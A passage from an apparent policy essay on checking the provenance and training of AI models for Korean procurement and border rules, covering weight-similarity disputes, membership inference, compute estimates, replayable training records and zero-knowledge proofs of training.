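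Upstage replied the next day. Its chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government while about 2,000 more watched online, according to Digital Today. He argued that unrelated models normally have similar LayerNorm weights, and he turned out to be right.

Some of Kim's other arguments were weaker. He said that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, and that this showed the other 99.9996% were completely different. But Ko had not compared the other weights, so Ko's figures could not show whether they differed. Kim also said that Solar Open shared only 80,000 of its 196,000 vocabulary entries with the other model, or 41%, when models of the same family usually share over 70%. But those shared entries make up 53% of the other model's vocabulary of about 150,000. A developer can also change a model's vocabulary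 while keeping most of its weights, so the overlap is weak evidence for or against shared ancestry.

The logs and checkpoints were much better evidence. A company that had started from GLM would have no early checkpoints with nearly random weights, so it would have to fake a plausible series of files from that stage to the finished model. Still, a presentation can show only that such records exist. To confirm that the recorded training run produced the published weights, somebody would have to repeat parts of it, and the news accounts do not describe anyone doing that.

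Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had gone public before checking further because the model was a matter of national interest. The science minister and the president's AI adviser praised the debate.

### Why the similarity score misled

Ko's measure was cosine similarity, which treats each list of weights as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides the total by the arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

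LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and cluster around a common value, so even unrelated sets of weights can have a high cosine similarity. The lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) run in opposite directions, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98 / 3.02, or about 0.99. Longer lists of unrelated numbers that vary by about 10% around their average will also score about 0.99.

Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's average before comparing them. The two short lists then score −1, because their patterns are opposite. For two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers, the correlation is usually within about 0.03 of zero.

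*Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, from the accuser's own company, Sionic AI, repeated the comparison with this correction. It also added INTELLECT-3, which was derived from GLM, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to it. The table gives each pair's scores for the layer with the highest cosine similarity.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Known relationship |
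|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 | Disputed |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | About 1 | About 1 | Fine-tuned from GLM |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 | None |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.02 | None |

Solar Open is no more similar to GLM than Phi is. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM, in case any copied layers had been moved, and found no match.

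This removes Ko's evidence but does not by itself clear Upstage. The order of the 4,096 entries is arbitrary, so a developer could shuffle them in the same way throughout a copied model without changing its behavior, and the correlation would drop to about zero. Sorting the values before comparing them would expose a simple shuffle, but the developer could also rescale the LayerNorm weights and make the opposite change in the weights that follow. Sionic AI accepts that LayerNorm weights alone cannot establish a model's ancestry and recommends two published methods. HuRef uses the overall direction of a model's parameters, which fine-tuning hardly changes. REEF runs two models on the same inputs and compares their internal activity, so shuffling the entries does not hide the copying.

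A supervisor who suspected that a startup was selling a renamed K3 could use these methods, because Moonshot publishes K3's weights. They would be much less useful for checking whether K3 was distilled from Claude, because a distilled model copies only the other model's answers and can start from random weights. A supervisor with access to Claude's weights might use REEF to find some resemblance in how the two models process text, but models trained on much the same web pages may also resemble each other.

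### Why Naver was removed

Naver's case was simpler. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models to turn images into numbers that the rest of the model could process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) cites an analysis that found a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of 98.98% between the two companies' encoders. The Pearson correlation is the stronger evidence, since unrelated encoders would have scored near zero.

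The ministry did not have to rely on that analysis. In a 15 January briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Naver's technical report had disclosed its use of an open model's weights for its video and audio encoders. He objected that Naver had kept those weights frozen instead of training them further. Naver was among the top four teams on points, but the ministry removed it for failing the independence requirement. It eliminated NC AI because of its score.

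Naver disputed part of this, and Lee reports that the company said it had fine-tuned the encoder with additional training of its own. A high correlation is consistent with both accounts, because INTELLECT-3 also has a correlation of about 1 with GLM although its developer changed up to 96% of the LayerNorm values in some early layers. An inspector with the right version of Qwen could distinguish between the accounts by comparing the exact values. Naver also said that it had an encoder of its own and that the borrowed part was small. The ministry received this explanation after the evaluation had begun and disregarded it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

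It was fair to hold Naver to a condition in the call for applications, but the ministry had left that condition vague. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비…"프롬 스크래치·오픈소스 기준 손본다* (2026) reports that Ryu conceded the programme had started before every criterion was settled. He promised more detailed rules for the second round, including scores that vary with the degree of original training.

Critics questioned the requirement itself. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, said in Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that what matters is the rights and control needed to modify and run a model. On that view Naver had a good case, since the ministry agreed that the encoders carried no licensing problem. Lim Jung-hwan, who runs the startup Motif Technologies, argued in ZDNet Korea's *외부 칩·OS 쓴 삼성폰도 독자 제품…AI 독자성, '기여도'에 달렸다* (2026)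 that a company could copy the design of Llama 3 exactly and retrain it from random weights, but hardly anyone would call the result an independent Korean model.

I think both objections arise from the ministry's use of one fact, where the weights came from, as a proxy for something broader. The advantage of this fact is that an inspector can often check it.

Motif later filled the vacant place. It was eliminated in August 2026 for lower marks on practical use, although The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that its model had the highest benchmark score of any from outside the United States and China. The ministry expects to choose the final two teams early in 2027.

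### What carries over to a border

Checking was much easier in the Korean programme because it was procurement, and the teams wanted something from the state. Each remaining team was due to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, at a rental cost of some 40 billion won (유, 2026, *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’*). A team therefore had good reason to open its logs to the ministry's experts, unlike a foreign developer that has already published its weights.

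An importing state could use the same form of rule, asking whether training began from random weights and, if not, whose weights the developer used. It could demand early checkpoints as evidence and compare the finished file with the main published models. The comparison would take little effort and would catch a carelessly renamed copy of one of those models, but it could not identify a parent model that nobody outside its developer had seen.

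Refusing every model found to have a foreign ancestor would be harsh. The National Law Review notes that the UAE's K2 Think was built on Qwen and that Singapore's flagship SEA-LION moved to a Qwen base, so other governments' national models would be among the first to fail. If developers had to name the ancestor instead, buyers would learn about the dependence without the model being kept out.

### Membership inference, step by step

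Weight comparison concerns ancestry. To learn about training data from a finished model, researchers mostly use membership inference. A basic version works like this:

1. The tester feeds the text to the model and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.
2. The tester averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The result is called the loss, and a low loss means that the model predicted the text well.
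3. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them, so the tester corrects for this, for instance by subtracting the loss of a second model on the same text.
4. If the corrected loss is below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

The test needs token probabilities. Anyone with the weights can compute them, but many closed services do not reveal them.

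Researchers evaluate a test on texts they already know to be inside or outside the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of outside texts that it flags. Researchers often summarize the two rates with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one against the other as the threshold for flagging a text changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen outside text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

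When a test is used to accuse a developer, its false-positive rate matters more than its AUC. Suppose an authority tests 10,000 books, of which the developer trained on 100, and the test catches 5% of those 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 5 books correctly and 99 wrongly.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five such methods on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, whose training set, the Pile, is public. For most kinds of text the AUC was below 0.6, barely better than guessing. This seems to be mostly because the models were trained on a huge dataset for only about one pass, which leaves little trace of any one document, and because many outside texts shared phrases with the training data. The paper attributes some earlier, better results to comparing older training texts with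 newer outside ones, so that a test could succeed by detecting the difference in date.

These tests may simply have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore tried a method that needs much more computation in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checked which group the target model resembled. Their models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The method beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. Random differences between training runs could also reverse many of the verdicts on individual texts.

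An importing authority could not easily use this method on a frontier model, because it would have to pay for many training runs of that size and find a close substitute for the developer's data.

### Can such a test prove that a text was used?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that such tests generally cannot provide this proof, because their false-positive rate cannot be measured reliably. If a newspaper's test flags its articles, that is convincing only if the test would rarely flag them in a model that had not used them. To measure how often that happens, the newspaper would need models trained in the same way without its articles. It cannot train them, and it does not know what else was in the data.

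The newspaper could try to estimate the rate from articles it published after the model was finished, but those cover later events, and the test may respond to that difference. It could instead use unpublished drafts from the right period. However, other websites will have quoted and summarised the published articles, so the model's results could suggest more familiarity with those articles than with the drafts even if it was never trained on the newspaper's own pages.

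I find this argument persuasive for the case it addresses, a claim made to a sceptical third party about a model nobody can retrain. An authority could still use the tests to decide which developers to question, because a mistake there would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than a market ban.

Zhang and colleagues allow exceptions where the chance of a false positive can be calculated. One is a planted random string, which requires no retraining. Before publishing a page, the owner draws one string at random from, say, 1,000 candidates, hides it in the page and keeps the other 999 private. Later the owner ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the page did not influence the model, the planted string is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

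This method works only if the owner plants the string before the developer collects the data. It can also fail if the developer filters out odd strings or the model doesn't remember one that it saw only once. A state that wanted to use the method at its border could ask its publishers and archives to start planting strings now, then test models trained afterwards. Anthropic could try something similar with the answers it gives to suspected distillers, if it could find random variations that survive training.

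The other exception is verbatim extraction, in which a model reproduces a passage that was not in the prompt and is too long and unusual to be a coincidence. This requires no planning, but it works only for passages the model has memorised and will still reproduce. With either method, a positive result also doesn't show how the text got into the model. The developer might have copied it from the owner's site or another site, or inherited it with someone else's weights.

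### Why a clean result proves so little

Many border conditions would require the authority to find the opposite, that the developer did not use certain data. The test in the earlier example catches 5% of training texts and wrongly flags 1% of others. If the authority thought it 50% likely that the developer had used a particular book, a negative result would lower that only to about 49%.

Testing a whole collection is more informative. On 1,000 pirated books, the same test should flag around 50 if the developer used them all and around 10 if it used none. A count near 10 would then be evidence against wholesale use, provided the 1% figure was right, but Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can establish that figure. The count would still do little to distinguish a developer that had used 20 of the books from one that had used none, and it would provide no evidence about material the authority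 did not have or had not thought to test.

South Korea's ministry faced a version of this in the second round, during a controversy over benchmark scores. Its review found no evidence of memorisation or overfitting, according to *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif’s Elimination* (Kim, 2026). That finding is a reasonable basis for accepting a score, but it doesn't show that no test question was in the training data.

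### Why the weights do not show total compute

A model's size is a poor guide to how much computing went into it. Upstage's second model is more than twice as large as its first, but by the 6ND formula it took less compute to pre-train. The token counts below come from Upstage's model cards, including the one for *Solar Open 2 250B*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Declared tokens | 6ND estimate |
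|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 102 billion | 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | About 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |

As with DeepSeek-V3, the token counts come only from the developer. An inspector would struggle to infer them from how well the model predicts text. More training generally improves prediction, but so do better data, better algorithms and distillation, so a capable model might have had a long training run or an efficient one. Failed experiments and discarded synthetic data may also leave no trace in the final weights.

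Upstage also declares 2 million hours on B200 chips for the second model. At full 16-bit speed, about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, those hours would allow 1.6 × 10^25 operations, some 15 times the 6ND estimate. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since chips never run at full speed and the hours may include work other than pre-training. But the EU's threshold of 10^25 falls between the two figures, and the weights cannot show where between them the true total lies.

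The Korean ministry can check the declared computing time in a way a border authority could not, because it supplied chips itself. It gave each team around 768 B200s in the first half of 2026. Those would take about three and a half months to provide 2 million chip-hours, so the declared figure is at least possible. If Upstage also used other chips, the ministry would have to find that out from the company's records or from whoever owned them.

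## Training records that an inspector can replay

In the Upstage case, no inspector seems to have repeated any of the logged training to confirm that the records were genuine. Researchers have been working out how to do this since 2021. The developer keeps a detailed record during training, and an inspector later repeats parts of the training and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

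The inspector replays training in short segments because a whole run has no single correct result. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. But a few training steps from a known starting point, on known data, should give almost exactly the same weights every time.

### Fixing the record in advance

A developer that knew which segments the inspector would choose could record only those segments honestly, so it has to lock in the whole record before the inspector chooses. It can do this with a cryptographic commitment. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 32 bytes long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string or work back from the string to the file. The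 developer sends the string to the inspector during training. If the developer hands over the file years later, the inspector can hash it and compare the strings to see whether it is the same file.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses commitments to audit fine-tuning that a customer has paid another company to do. The company commits to a record of every training step, adding a random number to each record so that outsiders cannot test guesses about its contents. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the company has sealed the full sequence. In the full design, the draw depends on a public source of random numbers that neither side can predict, but the prototype generated them locally.

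A commitment stops a developer from changing its training record after learning what the inspector will check. It does not make the record true, since the developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a company to be able to prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. Their method works like this:

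1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which data it used at each step, and a hash of that data.
2. It encrypts the record so that only the inspector can read it, then signs and publishes it, with a timestamp if it wishes.
3. The inspector checks the starting weights, which must either look random or come with a training record of their own.
4. The inspector measures how far the weights moved between saved copies and picks the largest movements from each pass through the data.
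5. For each one, the inspector loads the earlier copy, repeats the training, and accepts the segment if the result is within a set distance of the later copy.

The third step is close to South Korea's from-scratch requirement. In experiments, a statistical test could tell one model's weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps, and the other model's after a single step. A company that started from a lightly trained model and claimed its weights were random would probably fail the test.

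Both models, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, were small image-recognition models, each trained on 50,000 small pictures. The method was also meant to stop cheats who want to avoid the cost of training, but a border authority has to worry about a developer that will spend extra to hide something.

Published attacks defeated early versions of proof-of-learning, and later designs claim to resist them.

### Proof-of-training-data

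*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of a developer with a large budget and a dataset to hide. The developer gives the inspector a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and saved weights. Two further checks supplement the inspector's replay of the training.

One check ties the order of the data to its contents. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and combines the hashes with a small random number to make a seed. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order in which the program reads the data. If the developer later swaps even one item, the seed and the whole order change, and the new order no longer fits the saved weights. The inspector needs only the hashes and the random number to recompute the seed.

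The other check relies on a model predicting text unusually well just after training on it. Membership inference works badly on finished language models partly because this effect fades, but the inspector has copies of the model from throughout the run. The inspector can run those copies on 1% of the declared text and check whether predictions of each batch improve sharply at its declared point in the run.

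Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion training tokens, and on Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The familiarity test reliably separated honestly reported GPT-2 segments from ones where training had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The two checks together used about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the compute needed to replay segments.

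The familiarity test can support a claim that the developer used a particular archive, but it cannot find undeclared data, because the inspector does not know which text to try. To check that the developer used nothing else, the inspector has to replay the training. Replay revealed the additions that Choi and colleagues tried, the smallest of which was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. They accept that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations.

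### How many segments to check

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats k of them, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With 1% of the segments false, 300 checks give about a 95% chance. With 0.01% false, the same 300 checks give about 3%.

The formula suggests that random checks can help enforce a rule about total compute. Suppose a developer declares 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, but used 1.2 × 10^25. The hidden part is a quarter of the declared total. If the developer hid it by doubling the work in some segments, a quarter of all segments would be false, and ten random checks would have a 94% chance of catching at least one. Packing the extra work into fewer segments would probably make the weights move unusually far in those segments, so it makes sense to check the segments with the largest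 movements as well as random ones.

The chance of detection is much lower for a small forbidden dataset. If Meta had divided Llama 3.1 405B's 15.6 trillion training tokens into 10,000 segments, each would have contained about 1.6 billion, so a billion tokens of pirated books would fit into one segment. An inspector would have a 3% chance of finding that segment with 300 checks, and would have to repeat 9,500 segments to reach 95%. Changing the segment length makes little difference, because when the false part is all in one place, the chance of finding it is roughly the share of the run that the inspector repeats. A 3% chance of being caught deters a developer only if the penalty is more than about 33 times the gain from cheating.

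Repeating 3% of a run that size would take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, or about 640,000 H100 chip-hours at half of peak speed. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.3 million, which a government could afford.

Training records that can be replayed take a lot of storage. Xia and colleagues stress that restarting training requires not only the weights but also the running averages the program keeps for every parameter, its place in the data and the state of its random-number generator. At ten bytes per parameter, each saved copy of a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 4 terabytes, and 10,000 copies would take 40 petabytes. A developer could save fewer copies, but each check would then take longer.

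Xia and colleagues tried concentrating checks on steps where the reported loss or the size of the update looked odd. Compared with random sampling at the same 90% chance of selecting a false step, this cut the time for a complete audit by 49% in one test with falsified learning rates and by 67% in another. But when the company had skipped updates, the false steps did not look odd, and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers also used their knowledge of which steps were false to set the number of checks, and a real inspector would not have that knowledge.

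### Why honest replays disagree

The inspector's weights will usually differ slightly from the developer's even if both are honest. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after most operations, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Different chips divide up the work differently. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this sum as an example:

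65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 gives 0.0020, but an Nvidia L40S gives 0, because a chip can lose the small numbers when it adds them to a large one.

Training repeats such sums trillions of times, and each step carries forward the errors of the previous one. In the ResNet-20 experiment by Jia and colleagues, repeating one step reproduced the weights to within about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. After a whole run, the gap was about 96% of that distance. The software's setting for repeatable results reduced this gap to about 57%, but did not help with ResNet-50.

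An inspector who compares weights therefore has to allow enough tolerance for honest developers to pass, but too much would let a small falsification pass as rounding error. For example, a developer could spread a billion forbidden tokens evenly over Llama's training, so that they made up less than 0.01% of each segment. Every segment would be false, but the effect on each one might be too small to notice.

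Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, keep a tolerance but set it more carefully. They compare gradients, the changes that the training calculation calls for, because later processing can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They also check how differences are spread across the model, since a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places. They set the limits by running the same honest training on different chips, and their tests used ten GPUs. They report that OVIG caught every attack they tried, while an attack they designed got past both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one setting. In a test on a Qwen3 model, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation.

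These are the designers' own tests, and they cover only post-training. OVIG also aims to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients.

Any tolerance also creates a risk for honest developers. When Su and colleagues reused their limits on other chips and datasets, honest work failed 0.055% of the time on average. If that rate applied independently to each of 300 checks, an honest developer would have about a 15% chance of failing at least one. A border authority should therefore respond to a single mismatch by investigating further, and refuse entry only if it cannot find an innocent explanation.

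### Making the replay exact

If the inspector could reproduce the weights exactly, it would be enough to compare hashes, with no tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) achieved this on three types of Nvidia chip in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the results as it goes. Two chips then usually agree, but when a result is almost halfway between two rounded values, one may round up and the other down. The developer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the inspector rounds the same way.

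Researchers trained ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, from random weights and fine-tuned GPT-2, which is listed at 117 million. The developer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the inspector's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step, although the inspector needed only around 20 of the logged choices per step.

In this scheme the auditor repeats the entire run, which would be far too expensive for a frontier model, but its way of settling disputes is more useful. Each side hashes its saved weights and keeps combining the hashes in pairs until one hash represents the whole run. If the two final hashes differ, the sides work back through the pairs to find the first point where they disagree. For a run of 80,000 steps with a hash for each, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then repeats only one step.

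*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes what seems to be the largest pre-training run built for exact replay. Their employer, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. Its software fixes the order of the data and of every addition so that different machines get identical results. Gensyn published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and full checkpoints every 100 steps. According to Donaghy and colleagues, anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary Nvidia chip, a standard processor or an Apple computer and get the same result to the last bit. They propose that many volunteers check a few steps each, rather than expecting one inspector to repeat them all.

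Exact replay would catch even a tiny amount of undeclared data in the steps the inspector repeats. A developer could no longer hide its forbidden billion tokens by spreading them thinly over many steps. It would have to put them in a few steps, which random sampling is most likely to miss. Gensyn's volunteers could together check every step because everything is public, but an inspector working with confidential records would not have that help.

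With this method, Gensyn's training on the full cluster ran about five times slower than a standard optimised version. If the ratio held at larger scale, a frontier run of two to six months would take between ten months and two and a half years on the same chips. Nobody knows whether it would hold, because OPEN-1B's training used about a ten-thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B's, by the 6ND formula. Gensyn's software library is also proprietary, and a government would want to examine it before relying on its results.

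Badash and colleagues avoid slowing down the developer by having the inspector imitate the developer's chip. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add when they multiply matrices, the operation that dominates training. Their software, running on an ordinary processor, reproduced large multiplications exactly in every test. If a training record matched only one generation's arithmetic, that might also be some evidence of which generation did the work, but it could not show whether a particular chip was smuggled. Matrix multiplication is only part of a training step, and the inspector must know which type of chip the developer used.

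Exact replay already works on larger models for fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so far fewer weights changed at each step than in pre-training.

### No records, no proof

Verification by replay depends on records the developer made during training. A developer that kept none cannot recreate them afterwards, because it no longer has the intermediate weights and repeating the run would produce different ones. It could construct a plausible record from the finished model, but a dishonest developer could do the same. Choi and colleagues note that fake transcripts are not hard to create in general, which is why their protocol restricts the training runs it accepts. The only full remedy is to train a new model and keep records during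 training.

Many developers saved checkpoints in case the run crashed, and kept logs, but did not commit to either. An inspector could still replay segments of the training from these files, but could not tell when the developer made them. The inspector would also probably have only some of the settings and random numbers needed to restart the training exactly.

A developer might instead offer to remove forbidden data from a finished model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) uses a log modelled on proof-of-learning to argue that a claim of removal is not always well defined. The authority would have to decide what counts as removal and would need a record of the procedure.

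A border condition based on replay could apply only to models whose training began after developers knew which records to keep. But hashes of those records take little effort to produce and file. A government that might want proof in a few years could ask developers to start filing them now, without seeing any data itself, and decide later whether to inspect.

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and with it much of post-training, because the model produces its training examples as it goes and the developer cannot fix their order in advance. Replay shows which files the developer used, but not whether the developer had permission to use them or whether another company's model wrote them. Moonshot could have used a replayable training record to show exactly what went into K3, but an inspector would still have had to search those files for Claude's answers.

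A true record of one run also doesn't show whether there were others. The developer may have trained a second model that it never declared, or a larger one whose outputs appear in the record only as data. Finding those models requires monitoring, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

### Where could the replay take place?

The inspector needs the data, the code, the saved weights and chips that can repeat the calculation. Few developers would give all of this to a foreign government. The training data may include licensed archives and users' conversations, and the last checkpoint is the model itself. Under a control like 4E091, an American developer might have needed an export licence to send its records to a foreign inspector. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that, for closed models, their scheme works only if the developer trusts the auditors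 with the weights.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the inspector could instead pick a segment and have the developer repeat it in the developer's own data centre, saving the weights more often. The inspector then picks a piece of that segment, and the two sides repeat the process until the piece is small enough to replay on the inspector's own chips. This reduces the hardware the inspector needs, but a false segment may contain only one false piece, which the inspector could miss in any round. The inspector must also receive the data and weights for the last piece, unless the two sides have a machine they both trust.

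Choi and colleagues also suggest using a cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The developer would give the inspector only hashes in advance and bring the files to the site. The inspector's software would check the files against the hashes, repeat the chosen segments of training and report whether the results matched. The inspector could also use the site to search the data for forbidden works, which would be necessary anyway because a successful replay only confirms which data the developer used.

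Two rival states would have difficulty agreeing on which machines to use. Each would suspect hidden functions in equipment the other had supplied, and the importing state would also worry that the software would report a match even when the results differed. Exact replay would help a little, because each side could bring its own computer and the results should be identical. If they were not, an arbiter could repeat the first disputed step.

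The choice of chips could also be a political problem. An American inspector checking a model trained on Huawei chips would need some of those chips or software that reproduced their arithmetic, and neither Hawkeye nor OPEN-1B reports testing any. If a Chinese developer had trained on Nvidia's most advanced chips, the site would have to be somewhere those chips could legally go.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a smaller version of the neutral site, a protected area inside a chip where a customer can repeat recorded blocks of a proprietary model's training. The developer and the customer must then trust the chip's maker. With a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector would not see the data, but Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for an image model with 10 million parameters.

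## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

An inspector would not need a large computer to check a zero-knowledge proof, but producing the proof takes a great deal of computation. Secure hardware requires far less, but the inspector has to trust the company that made the chip.

### How a proof of training works

The developer first commits to the training data and the starting weights, as in the replay schemes. It then writes out each training step as a very long list of equations, which cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the change to the weights. If every equation holds, the developer did the step correctly.

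Checking the equations one at a time would take as long as training and would reveal the data. Cryptographers use random tests instead. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C. The inspector picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

The two sides agree if C is right and almost certainly differ if even one entry of C is wrong. For square matrices with 16,384 rows, a typical width in Llama 3.1 405B, computing C takes 4.4 × 10^12 multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes about 8 × 10^8, over 5,000 times fewer. Proofs of training use a more elaborate test that works on committed numbers, so the inspector learns that the two sides agree without seeing A, B or C. For functions that are not simple sums and products, the developer proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

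These tests need exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. Most systems therefore convert the model's numbers to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one a chip would normally do.

To chain the steps, the developer commits to the new weights after each one. It then proves that this step was correct and that the proof for all earlier steps was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, however long it is.

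The inspector then knows that the stated procedure, applied to the committed data and starting weights, produced the committed final weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the inspector usually also learns the procedure, often a trade secret, because the checking program has to include it.

A proof of every training step would also support some claims about what was not used in training, which replaying a sample of steps cannot. If the developer proves that it trained the model from random weights on ten million committed documents, no other document went into that run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the developer trains on anything outside an approved set or exceeds a quota for some kind of data. The developer can also reveal rough totals, such as the amount of export-controlled data,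 without identifying individual items.

An authority could also ask new questions about the training data after the model has entered the country. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from the committed data. Auditors can then request the result of any calculation on the hidden data, so they could check whether it includes a book that nobody had thought to ask about earlier.

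### What researchers have proved so far

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a system known as Kaizen. They tested it on an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. Each step took 15 minutes to prove. The proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check, and neither figure grows with the number of steps or the size of the dataset. (The 22 minutes that Srivastava and colleagues cite may be from an earlier version of the same work.)

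*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves training steps for a model with 13 billion parameters, which seems to be the largest in any published proof of a training step. The training is fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Proving one step on a single example took 249 seconds on an Nvidia A100, plus 554 seconds to make the commitments. Checking the proof took under four seconds.

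Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report faster results, but their method proves a model's test score, not how it was trained. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. By adding up separate measurements of the main operations, they estimate that a proof for 512 tokens would take 131 seconds on a model with 13 billion parameters. The score does not measure how much compute the training took. However, an authority could use the method for membership inference on a closed model, since the developer can prove how well the model predicts a chosen text without releasing the weights. The authority would still not know the false-positive rate of the membership test.

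### The gap to a frontier run

The zkLoRA result allows a rough estimate of the gap. Assume that the example was 2,048 tokens long. LoRA skips about a third of the usual computation because most weights do not change, so the step took roughly:

4 × (1.3 × 10^10) × 2,048 ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 operations

Training Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model, took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about 3.6 × 10^11 times as many as the largest training step anyone has proved.

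If proving time grew in proportion, a proof of the whole run would take about 8 × 10^10 hours on one A100. On 16,384 A100s, the same number of chips Meta used for training, it would take about 550 years and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $160 billion. Meta's H100s could do the training itself in 54 days at half of peak speed, so proving would take about 3,700 times as long as training.

That figure is probably too optimistic, since it leaves out the computation needed to chain the steps together and to prove changes to all the weights. Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used in training. On either figure, no developer could afford to prove every step, though an inspector could check a proof in seconds.

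### A proposal for frontier training

In June 2026, Pierre Peigné-Lefebvre of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris and his co-authors, Nguyen and Wang, argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that developers could avoid most of this cost. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. Nobody has built the full system, and nearly all of its cost figures are estimates.

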